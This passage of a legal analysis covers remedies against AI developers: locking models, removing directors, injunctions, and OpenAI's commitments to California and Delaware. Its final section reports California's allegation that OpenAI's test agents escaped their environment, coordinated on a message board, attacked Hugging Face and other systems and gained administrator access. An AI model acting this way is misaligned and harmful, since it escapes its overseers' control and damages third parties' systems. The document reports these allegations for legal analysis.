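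Settlement is riskier when the plaintiff sues over a danger to the public. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a private plaintiff who wins a deletion order might sell the developer permission to keep the model, because that plaintiff is the person who was harmed. A donor or competitor could make the same deal and leave the public exposed to the danger. The judge should therefore bar the plaintiff from giving up the order without the consent of the attorney general or the approval of the court.

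In most governance cases, a judge could get the main benefit of deletion by ordering the model encrypted and restricting access to it. The developer would encrypt one copy and delete the rest, and a custodian chosen by the court would hold the key, so nobody could run the model without permission. The Everalbum order let the company keep material it needed as evidence, so storing a model for a legal purpose would not be new.

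A developer can get a locked model back if an appeals court reverses the decision or the safety committee later approves the model. Researchers could also study it under supervision. The main risk of storing a locked model is theft, so a judge should still order deletion if the model is too dangerous to store. For any other model, the developer would find it much harder to argue that a locking order was disproportionate, because it could get the model back by completing the review it had skipped.

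## Removing directors and executives

If a court restricts access to a model but leaves the same people in charge, they can train another one. Removing those people addresses that risk more directly and often requires no lawsuit, because a board or a controlling shareholder can do it by vote, sometimes within a day.

### Removal by vote

A company's board appoints its executives and can normally dismiss them at any time, although the company may owe them severance pay. But the directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove a fellow director. Only the stockholders can, usually by majority vote. If a chief executive is also a director, the board can therefore dismiss them as chief executive but cannot remove them from the board.

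A charity's bylaws can let its board remove a director. In *Bishop Gassis v Corkery* (2014), the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld a charity board's removal of a director by a two-thirds vote because the bylaws allowed it. OpenAI's nonprofit directors also had the power to remove colleagues, so in November 2023 they could remove Sam Altman from the board as well as from his job as CEO. In California, anyone with the right to designate a charity's director can normally remove that director without giving a reason, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law*.

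Stockholders can also act quickly. Unless a company's charter provides otherwise, section 228 of the Delaware Code lets them act without a meeting or advance notice if the holders of enough votes sign a written consent. The OpenAI Foundation alone elects the directors of OpenAI Group, so it could probably replace the whole Group board with one signed document. The new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. However, the two boards largely overlap, so most of the Foundation's directors would be removing themselves from the Group board.

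Meta's board could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he has enough votes to replace the board afterwards. Anthropic's founders have less protection because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally remove a majority of the directors.

Directors who expect to lose a vote sometimes change the voting rules first. In *Johnston v. Pedersen* (2011), a company's directors issued a new class of stock and argued that nobody could remove them without the consent of that class's holders. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that the directors honestly believed they were helping the company, but still found them disloyal because they had designed the stock to stop a rival group from winning. The court let the stockholders' new board take over.

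### When two people claim the same post

Under section 225 of Delaware's corporation law, any stockholder or director, or an officer whose position is disputed, can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a post. The judge considers whether the removal or appointment was lawful, not who would run the company better.

These cases move fast. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery determines proper board membership* (2025) describes *Dalby v. Kastner*, which went to trial less than three months after the complaint. The company's lawyer had used company money and corporate procedures to help one group of directors oust another director. In August 2025 the court ruled that the ouster was improper.

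A California judge granted a preliminary injunction reinstating Margaret Summers after a similar removal from the board of Wildlife Waystation, an animal sanctuary. Norton Rose Fulbright (2017), the law firm that represented her, reports that she had been investigating possible self-dealing by the sanctuary's founder. If an AI developer's board improperly expelled a director who objected to a model release, that director could seek the same remedy. Reinstatement might change the decision if the vote had been close.

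A removed leader may refuse to leave. In *Association for Los Angeles Deputy Sheriffs v. Macias* (Justia), a union's removed president, Macias, and his allies tried to stay in charge. They told staff that he was still president and took $100,000 from a political fund to hire a law firm. The union got a temporary restraining order for the return of the money and, several weeks later, an injunction that barred Macias from claiming to be a director. The trial over damages took place four years later. At an AI developer, control of passwords, computing accounts and model weights would be more urgent than recovering money, so the first order should cover them.

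### Removal by a judge

California and Delaware take very different approaches to removing a director who holds the seat lawfully but has abused it.

In California, a judge can remove a charity's director under section 5223 in the same lawsuit that proves the misconduct, and can bar the director from re-election for a set period, according to Public.Law. The section does not cover executives. A donor cannot sue under it but might still get a director removed indirectly, because the rest of the board may declare a director's seat vacant if any court finds in a final judgment that the director breached certain duties.

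In Delaware, removal usually takes two cases. Under section 225(c), the Court of Chancery can remove a director only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The director has a felony conviction connected with the job, or a court has already ruled that the director was disloyal to the corporation.
2. The corporation, or a stockholder acting on its behalf, brings a new lawsuit for removal.
3. The judge finds that the director did not act in good faith.
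4. Removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the corporation.

Vice Chancellor John Noble enforced the first condition strictly in *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012). The company accused one of its directors of obstructing its fundraising so that he could invest cheaply and gain more control. It asked the court to find him disloyal and remove him in the same case. Noble dismissed the request for removal because there was no earlier judgment. He left open whether the court could remove directors outside section 225(c), but noted significant authority that it could not. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director Removal Statute* concluded that a direct suit for removal would be "very hard to win".

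That September, the court found that the director had been disloyal by leaking confidential information to pressure the company, Morris James reports. The ruling came more than eight months after Noble agreed to speed up the case, and the company would still have had to file a second case to remove the director.

The first judgment does not have to come from Delaware. If a federal judge in California found that an OpenAI director had been disloyal to the nonprofit, that ruling could support a removal case in Delaware. Neither a settlement in which the director admitted nothing nor a finding that the director had carelessly ignored safety warnings would support one. The last condition also makes safety cases harder, because the harm must be to the corporation and not to the public. A charity whose mission is to protect the public could argue that harm to the public is harm to the charity.

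Section 225(c) also covers only directors. A chief executive removed from the board under it could keep running the company unless the board fired them.

Section 226 allows a stockholder to ask a court to appoint a custodian, who temporarily takes charge and keeps the business running, if a divided board cannot make decisions, the stockholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. *Delaware Chancery Court Appoints Custodian for Deadlocked Corporation* (Pileggi, 2009) describes *Miller v. Miller*, in which two brothers each owned half of a company and the court appointed a custodian with limited powers for a limited time. If an AI developer's board split four to four over whether to stop a training run, a custodian might break the tie. But a board that unanimously drops its safety commitments is not deadlocked. Delaware courts can also appoint receivers, who take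 over a company's assets, but mainly when the company is insolvent (Delaware Code, *Subchapter XI. Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees*).

If a person has committed securities fraud and is unfit to serve, the SEC can ask a federal judge to bar them from being a director or officer of any public company. The bar can last for life, and it prevents an executive from taking the same role at a listed competitor. The bar would be a strong remedy at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX if a leader had lied to investors about safety. The bar would probably not keep anyone out of OpenAI before its planned listing.

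### Four bans and what they covered

Regulators have used these powers, or settlements based on them, against leaders of both charities and public companies.

| Case | Who was banned | Length | Posts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Hospitalized Veterans, 2013 | A defendant named Chapin | Life | Director, officer or trustee of any California charity |
| Wounded Warriors Support Group, 2018 | Four members of the Gregory family | Permanent | Operating, or sitting on the board of, any California charity |
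| Tesla, 2018 | Elon Musk | Three years | Chair of Tesla |
| National Rifle Association, 2024 | Wayne LaPierre | Ten years | Officer or director of the association or any entity it directly controls |

In *People v. Wounded Warriors Support Group*, filed in April 2017 (NASCO, *California Attorney General Becerra Recovers Nearly $8.8 Million*, 2018), California accused the Gregory family of taking money from two charities, one for veterans and one for horses. The jury found 3,430 illegal acts, including self-dealing, improper loans to directors and false reports to the state (Martinez Gazette, *Jury sides with California in charity fraud case*). About 19 months after the state sued, the court removed the directors, appointed a receiver and dissolved both charities.

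Musk cited this case when he asked for Altman and Greg Brockman to be removed from their positions at OpenAI. It shows that a California court can remove a charity's leaders after a jury verdict. But the Gregorys ran small family charities that the court was closing anyway, so it did not need to find new leaders. Musk's other example, involving Help Hospitalized Veterans, ended in a settlement. Besides Chapin's ban, the California Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement & Release* required the charity's chief executive to retire and leave its board within 60 days.

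New York's case against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, is a better comparison because the organisation survived. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in 2020 and asked the court to dissolve the NRA, but the judge refused in 2022. Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for more than three decades, announced his resignation in January 2024, just before the trial. The jury still found cause to remove him. It also found that he had breached his duties and caused $5.4 million of harm, of which he had already repaid about $1 million.

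Judge Joel Cohen decided the remedies without a jury and imposed the ten-year ban on 29 July 2024. He said that serving as an officer is a privilege and not a right. James had wanted a lifetime ban, according to *Court Rules No Financial Monitor For NRA* (2024) in American Rifleman, an NRA publication. Cohen refused her request for an independent monitor of the group's finances, which he thought would be slow, disruptive and expensive "without corresponding benefits". He also worried that government intrusion might chill the group's speech, according to *Judge bars former NRA CEO Wayne LaPierre from working for group* (Offenhartz, 2024).

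Removing one person was a limited response to the problems at the NRA. Offenhartz noted that several LaPierre loyalists still held senior posts, and an expert witness for the state called the policy manual "a dumpster fire". An AI developer opposing a monitor might repeat Cohen's arguments about cost and disruption. His concern about free speech would probably carry less weight in that case, because an AI developer, unlike the NRA, does not exist largely to campaign.

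An appeals court upheld the ban on LaPierre on 2 June 2026, almost six years after James sued. According to FindLaw's *People of the State of New York v. The National Rifle Association*, LaPierre argued that his resignation had made a ban unnecessary, but the judges disagreed because he could return without one. An executive who resigns just before trial can still face a ban, at least under New York law.

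The Tesla case was much faster. On 7 August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had secured funding to take Tesla private at $420 a share. The SEC said he had not discussed the price with any possible funder. It sued him on 27 September and asked a court to ban him from leading any public company, according to Gardner Business Media's *CEO Musk Agrees to Step Down as Tesla's Chairman*.

Two days later, Musk and the SEC settled, with Musk neither admitting nor denying the allegations. He agreed to step down as chairman within 45 days (Fortune, *Elon Musk Must Resign as Tesla Chairman in SEC Settlement*, 2018). Tesla had to appoint an independent chair and two more independent directors, and set up controls over Musk's public statements. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million (SEC, 2018).

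Musk remained Tesla's chief executive, a director and its largest shareholder. The SEC settled quickly by giving up most of what it had asked for. The settlement may have been enough for a misleading tweet, but it would have been a weak remedy for a decision that Musk could repeat as chief executive.

### How Altman and Huang came back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Former directors gave a fuller explanation at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, describing a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and "resistance to board oversight". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who removed him, testified that he had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

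The directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman, but they had not secured the support of the people they needed to run the company. The board named Mira Murati interim chief executive when it dismissed him, and Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman.

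Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it made the staff's threat to leave believable. By Monday morning it had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and was willing to take their colleagues too. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, so the staff could have continued much of the same work at a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

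Employees also had a strong financial reason to want the dismissal reversed quickly. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' stakes at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. An engineer whose stake was worth $3 million at the new price would have had about $1 million at the old one, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed. Many employees also trusted Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, so the planned sale does not prove that they signed for the money.

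Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. He regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

Jensen Huang's return to the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 also happened without court involvement. Huang had resigned amid reports of alleged affairs, including one with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, a suspicion he disputes. Nvidia's chair then said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). On Sunday 22 November, President Trump publicly called for his return. The next day, less than two weeks after Huang resigned, Nvidia announced that he was president, chief executive and a director again, according to *'I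 can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board acted after discussions about Huang's leadership and an assessment involving senior government officials. It is hard to know how much Trump's post mattered, because the board may already have been close to a decision.

The pressure came from employees and a large investor in Altman's case and from the president in Huang's. Both men were also difficult to replace. In January, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) had described Huang as unlikely to be fired soon.

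A court-ordered ban would have taken away both boards' freedom to change their minds. If a judge had barred Altman from OpenAI's board for five years, new directors could not have reappointed him in that time without returning to court. But the judge could not have made the employees stay, and a ban limited to OpenAI would not have stopped Altman from leading them at Microsoft.

### What remains after a leader leaves

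Removing the person who made a decision does not cancel the decision. If Altman and Brockman had lost their posts in May 2026, OpenAI Group would have remained a public benefit corporation, its investors would have kept their ordinary shares, and the profit caps would not have returned. The new chief executive would have reported to a board that supported the recapitalization.

Removal works better for decisions that a leader makes repeatedly than for one-off transactions. A chief executive who keeps overruling the safety team on model releases may be the main cause of the problem, and a successor could stop doing so from the next release. Removal also helps when the leader is blocking a correction that the other directors want. For a one-off transaction, it is mostly useful alongside another remedy, for instance to keep a director who arranged an unlawful deal from being in charge of unwinding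 it.

Under section 223 of Delaware's corporation law, a majority of the directors still in office can normally fill a vacancy, even if only a few are left. If a judge removes two of the eight directors who approved an unlawful deal, the other six can appoint two people who agree with them. If the judge removes five, the remaining directors are less than a majority of the full board, and stockholders with at least 10 percent of the relevant votes can ask the court to order an election. This option is useful at an ordinary company but helps little if one founder controls the election.

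A former leader may also have more power as an owner than as an employee. Brockman would keep his stake of almost $30 billion if he lost his job. If a founder owns 10 percent of a company's shares and each carries ten votes, while everyone else's shares carry one, the founder has about 53 percent of the votes. That founder could lose every official post and still elect a friendly board at the next stockholder meeting.

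### Making a removal last

The easiest improvement is for the plaintiff to propose an experienced interim chief executive before the hearing, ideally someone the research staff already know. OpenAI's board appointed two interim leaders within a few days, which made Altman's return look like the only way to restore order. Judges are reluctant to choose a company's permanent leader, but they may be willing to order the board to appoint someone independent of the person leaving. Tesla's settlement included a similar condition for its chair.

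The order should also cover informal roles. LaPierre may still speak publicly, raise funds and remain an NRA member, and the appeals court relied on this when it held that the ban did not violate his rights. A similar ban at an AI developer might let a former chief executive return as a highly paid adviser and keep directing the research. The Wounded Warriors order was stronger because it covered operating a charity as well as sitting on its board. For a developer, an order could bar the person from consulting, instructing staff or accessing unreleased models for two or three years, except for a short handover. It should leave the person free to criticise the company in public.

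Changing voting rights is the most far-reaching remedy. In the earlier example, converting the founder's shares to one vote each would reduce the founder's votes from 53 to 10 percent without taking any shares away. Alternatively, the shares could go into a voting trust, which Delaware law allows stockholders to set up by written agreement. An independent trustee would vote the shares while the founder kept the money they earn. A court would impose either change only if the votes were closely connected to the violation, so a plaintiff is more likely to get one in a settlement. The threat of a long ban could persuade a founder to accept either change.

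### The risk to safety work

The main objection to removing an AI developer's leaders is that it could make the company less safe. Researchers might leave for a competitor with weaker rules. An interim leader might not understand the models well enough to refuse a release, and other projects could distract the people who monitor the models. At OpenAI in 2023, for example, the board's attempt to exercise control nearly led the whole staff to leave for Microsoft.

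Keeping a leader can also damage safety work. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, left in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. The departures may have had other causes too, but they make it hard to argue that leaving Altman in charge protected the safety work.

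The objection is strongest when a court would remove several senior people at once, and weak when it would remove only a chair or one director who does not manage research. A judge can reduce the risk by allowing a short transition, such as the 45 days in the Tesla settlement or the 60 days at Help Hospitalized Veterans. During that time, the order could bar major releases and stop the outgoing leader from dismissing safety staff or weakening their authority. If the leader is likely to copy model weights or destroy evidence, the judge should cut off the leader's access immediately, even if the formal removal comes later.

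## Orders that govern future conduct

A judge can leave a developer's leaders in their jobs and still tell them how to run the company. Lawyers call a continuing order of this kind a structural injunction. The best-known American examples come from school desegregation and prison cases, in which judges supervised public institutions for decades. Companies usually face shorter and narrower versions in competition and consumer protection cases.

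An order governing future conduct suits a broken safety commitment because the plaintiff usually cares most about what the developer does next. It does not require anyone to return shares or destroy a model. But someone must check for years whether the company is obeying, and the order must be worded clearly enough for a judge to tell disobedience from a difference of opinion.

### What the order needs

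Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction must state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must or must not do. It cannot describe those acts by referring to another document, such as a company's safety policy.

Vague orders are also hard to enforce. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a judge should not hold someone in civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct.

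In technical cases the judge usually needs expert help to check compliance. The 2002 judgment that ended most of the Microsoft case set up a committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the government plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee had an office on Microsoft's campus and could read its source code and interview its staff. The judgment was due to expire after five years, but the court extended parts of it until May 2011 because Microsoft took so long to write usable technical documents for its competitors.

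Companies often resist court-appointed monitors. In 2013 a judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to check Apple's compliance with competition law after she found it had helped fix e-book prices. Apple complained about his first bill, $138,432 for two weeks, and tried to stop his work. A frontier AI developer could easily afford such fees, and would probably fight harder over a monitor's access to its unreleased models and research.

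If a company disobeys an order, a judge can hold it in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to make the company obey or to compensate the plaintiff. A fine meant to make the company obey normally stops growing once it complies. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and serious penalties require a jury trial.

This distinction limits how a plaintiff can draft the penalties. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had announced fixed fines for each future breach of a detailed order about a miners' strike. The fines passed $64 million. The Supreme Court held that $52 million of them were criminal, even though the union had known the amounts in advance, and threw them out because there had been no jury. A developer can agree to a schedule of fines in a settlement, but a judge who imposes one after a contested trial risks the same result.

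The order also needs an end date and a way to change its terms. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court let a party reopen a settlement order by showing a significant change in the facts or the law. AI changes so quickly that a developer could try to make that showing within a year or two. Scheduled reviews would let the judge update the technical limits without deciding each time whether the change was significant enough.

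### Musk's request for continuing control

Musk's proposed injunction would have permanently enforced OpenAI's "original charter commitments", backed by contempt power over releases, fundraising and corporate deals.

| Requirement | Musk's proposal | A version a court could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duty | Put safety first and keep research open | Release no new frontier model without the safety committee's written approval |
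| Somebody to check | The judge | An independent expert with access to the committee's records |
| Reporting | None described | A copy of the approval 14 days before release |
| Consequence | Contempt | The release waits, with contempt if OpenAI goes ahead anyway |
| End | None | Five years, with a review each year |

The commitments in Musk's proposal can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights is open research, but it may be unsafe if the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI could then have broken one of its duties whether or not it published them. The reference to an earlier charter would have been a problem under Rule 65(d) unless the order set out the promises in full.

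OpenAI called Musk's proposed injunction "not remotely administrable" because it had no endpoint or "workable limiting principle". This is a strong objection to his wording. If OpenAI made 40 releases and funding deals a year, and one in ten led to a dispute that took the judge two weeks, the judge would spend eight weeks a year on one company, often on technical questions with no clear legal answer.

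The objection does not rule out all supervision. The Microsoft committee oversaw complicated software for years and left the judge only the disputes it could not resolve. Musk also cited the independent overseer who monitored the J. Paul Getty Trust, a California arts charity, after its head misused money. That is a useful precedent for appointing an outsider, but the overseer was appointed under an agreement with the state's attorney general. He watched the charity's finances and governance, and did not decide anything like whether a new AI model was safe.

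Musk's injunction would work worst when applied to fundraising, because investors may refuse to commit billions of dollars if a judge can later find that the deal violated a principle. A duty to give notice of any deal that changes the nonprofit's voting rights would cover the main danger, and OpenAI's lawyers would know in advance which deals required notice.

### The Google search judgment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had unlawfully protected its monopoly in internet search. Google had paid Apple and other companies more than $26 billion in 2021 alone, mostly to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT testified that OpenAI would like to buy it.

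On 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He found the causal link between the violation and Google's dominance too weak, and pointed out that Google had not used Chrome to impose the unlawful contracts. Chrome also relies on Google's staff and computing systems, so it could not easily run as a separate business. He thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

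He chose rules for Google's future conduct instead. Under the judgment:

- Google may not make exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini AI app;
- it must share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors;
- it must supply search results and search advertising to those competitors for a limited time;
- it may still pay to be the default, but for no more than one year at a time;
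- a technical committee helps to enforce the terms, which last six years.

The committee's members must have expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI and data security. They cannot work for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join or the year after they leave.

Generative AI had hardly figured in the 2023 trial on liability, but Mehta wrote that it had "changed the course of this case". Companies such as OpenAI had the money and technology to compete with Google, which made him more cautious about breaking Google up. But Google could have used exclusive contracts to dominate AI assistants as it had dominated search, so he extended the ban on such contracts to Gemini, which had played no part in the original violation.

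That extension helps a plaintiff suing an AI developer, because the model in dispute will often be out of date by the time of judgment. A judge who finds that a developer skipped safety tests on one model can follow Mehta and write an order that also covers its successors, if there is evidence that the developer is likely to skip tests again.

The one-year limit is the easiest of Google's duties to enforce, since anyone who sees the contract can check it. It takes much more judgment to decide which companies are qualified competitors and how to give them data without exposing users' private searches, and these decisions are the main reason for having a committee.

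Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states in the case filed their own appeals the next month. The appeals court has issued no reported decision as of December 2026, so even this carefully drafted order could still change, more than six years after the government sued.

### Apple's contempt

*Epic Games v. Apple* shows how a company can obey the words of an injunction while defeating its purpose. Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in *Musk v. Altman*, also heard the case.

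Apple normally took a commission of up to 30 percent on digital purchases in iPhone apps and stopped developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. Epic, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued in 2020. In September 2021 Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims but found that Apple's ban on telling customers was unfair under California law. She ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons and links that sent customers to other payment systems.

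The injunction took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple then allowed links but charged up to 27 percent on purchases customers made within seven days of clicking one. It also restricted how the links looked and showed customers a full-screen warning.

On a $10 purchase, a developer who used Apple's payment system paid Apple $3. A developer who used a link paid Apple $2.70 and perhaps another 50 cents to a card processor, so using a link cost more. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

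Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025. Internal documents showed that Apple had considered options that would have opened the market but chosen one it expected to protect its revenue. She found that an Apple finance executive had lied under oath and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. "This is an injunction, not a negotiation," she wrote. She banned Apple from charging any commission on linked purchases.

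In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a complete ban on commissions went too far, because civil contempt is not meant to punish. It sent the case back for the judge to work out what Apple could fairly charge.

Apple's defence was that the 2021 order had not mentioned commissions. The defence failed, but the question was not settled until more than three and a half years after the order. A plaintiff drafting an order against an AI developer should anticipate how the developer could comply while changing as little as possible, and word the order to prevent this. For example, if an order required a safety committee's approval before any release, the developer might give the committee two hours to review a model, or call the launch a "preview". The order should therefore set a minimum review period and define a release by who can use the model.

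The Apple case also shows the value of internal records. Without them, Gonzalez Rogers might have seen only a high price and a plausible explanation for it.

### What OpenAI promised two states

The attorneys general of California and Delaware got promises about OpenAI's future conduct without a trial. OpenAI needed both not to oppose its restructuring, and they used that leverage for more than a year.

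OpenAI's biggest concession was over control. It dropped its first plan in May 2025 after discussions with the California and Delaware attorneys general and with other nonprofit groups, according to Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. While talks over the replacement plan continued into the autumn, the two attorneys general also warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued the company.

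In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he had secured commitments through "extensive negotiations" that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose, safety would have priority, and OpenAI would stay in California.

California put its terms in a memorandum of understanding that both sides signed. In Delaware, Jennings issued a statement that she did not object and listed the conditions she relied on.

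| | California's memorandum | Delaware's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | An internal committee reviews each model's safety and security | The Foundation's committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit |
| Control | The Foundation must approve a change of mission or a sale of material assets | The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and can remove them |
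| Notice | Continuing contact with the attorney general's office | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance |
| Likely route to court | A suit for breach of the agreement, or under charity law | A suit over the duties of the nonprofit's directors |

The memorandum is the stronger document because OpenAI signed it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes it as binding. Bonta could ask a court to make OpenAI do what it agreed to do. Jennings would probably have to rely on her general authority over Delaware charities and use the broken condition as evidence that the directors had failed in their duties.

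Neither document is a court order, so a breach is not contempt. If OpenAI released a model that the safety committee had voted to stop, Bonta would have to sue, show that OpenAI had probably broken the agreement, and persuade a judge to grant an injunction. The judge could hold OpenAI in contempt only if it then ignored the injunction.

The two offices could have avoided the early steps with a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge signs and can enforce immediately. But they would have had to file a case, and OpenAI might have refused. A private agreement was probably quicker, but it left the state with more to prove later.

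### Pressure to look at the deal again

The deal's first anniversary, in October 2026, prompted critics to assess whether OpenAI had kept to it. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. On 9 September, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline, the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as its second director who did not also sit on the Group's board. The other nine of its 11 directors still sat on both boards.

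OpenAI clearly kept this promise, but the promise was weak because two independent directors cannot outvote nine others. If Bonta wanted an independent board, he needed to ask for an independent majority. The vaguer commitments, such as prioritizing safety, may be closer to what critics want, but it is much harder to show that OpenAI has broken them.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to Bonta in 2026 to question whether OpenAI was putting its nonprofit mission first. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, the letter relied partly on evidence from *Musk v. Altman* that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they would personally gain. That evidence might help Bonta argue that he had approved the deal without knowing all the relevant facts.

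Critics had asked for much more before the approval. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* urged the attorney general to sue, halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to one or more separate nonprofits with independent boards. Moving the assets would have dealt directly with the overlapping boards. It would be harder now because a court would have to transfer the Foundation's shares and its power to appoint the Group's directors.

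If OpenAI breaks a condition, enforcing it would be easier for Bonta than trying to undo the deal, because he would not have to admit that the original approval was a mistake. A judge would also be more likely to order OpenAI to keep its promise than to cancel the deal. That order would leave the deal in place, so critics who want independent control would still be disappointed.

### California's lawsuit

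California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 16 November 2026 over the way it tests its models. The defendants in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 people or companies that the state has yet to name.

The main event was a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a research environment and reached the public internet. According to the state, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, taking about 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

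OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI deliberately removes or omits the safeguards of its public models while it trains and tests experimental ones. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping. The state alleges further attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information, and says agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

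Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena on 30 September 2026, five days after OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause ended the day after the subpoena. The state says that in response it received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson (2026) reports a further accusation in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, that OpenAI endangered both state and private computer systems.

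#### The two claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. It relies on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy that calls for continuous and robust monitoring.

This is a promising way to enforce a safety commitment. Bonta has to show that OpenAI described its practices in a way likely to deceive people, or that the practices were themselves unfair or unlawful. He does not have to prove that the policy was a contract or that it created a charitable trust. But a developer can reduce the risk of a deception claim by promising less or by publishing no safety policy.

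The second claim, public nuisance, has long been used against conduct that endangers or obstructs many people at once, such as polluting the air with factory smoke. California courts have extended it to commercial products. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began.

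OpenAI can argue that the Hugging Face attack mainly harmed one company and is over. The state answers that the danger comes from OpenAI's testing and that any computer connected to the internet could be next. If most of the more than 80 incidents were minor escapes that hurt nobody, the nuisance claim would be considerably weaker. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it the details of those incidents.

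#### What the state wants

Headwaters Wire lists four remedies: an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, disgorgement, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the disgorgement as giving up any profits from the allegedly risky practices. The complaint's title also includes "other equitable relief", but similar wording did little to help Musk when he relied on it.

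The penalties depend on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts, 80 violations by two defendants come to $400,000, which a company with revenue of $3 billion a month takes in about every six minutes. If each of the 17,600 hostile actions counts, the total is $88 million. A court might instead count misleading statements to customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

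Disgorgement would be hard to apply because an experimental model that isn't for sale brings in no sales revenue. The state might instead claim the money OpenAI saved by not paying for better monitoring, or part of the profit from products developed from the unsafe tests.

The injunction is therefore the most important request. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes it only as court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. Florida was more specific when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from users under 13 without their parents' consent. A court can check compliance with such an order fairly easily. California will eventually have to propose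 an equally specific order for the testing of AI agents.

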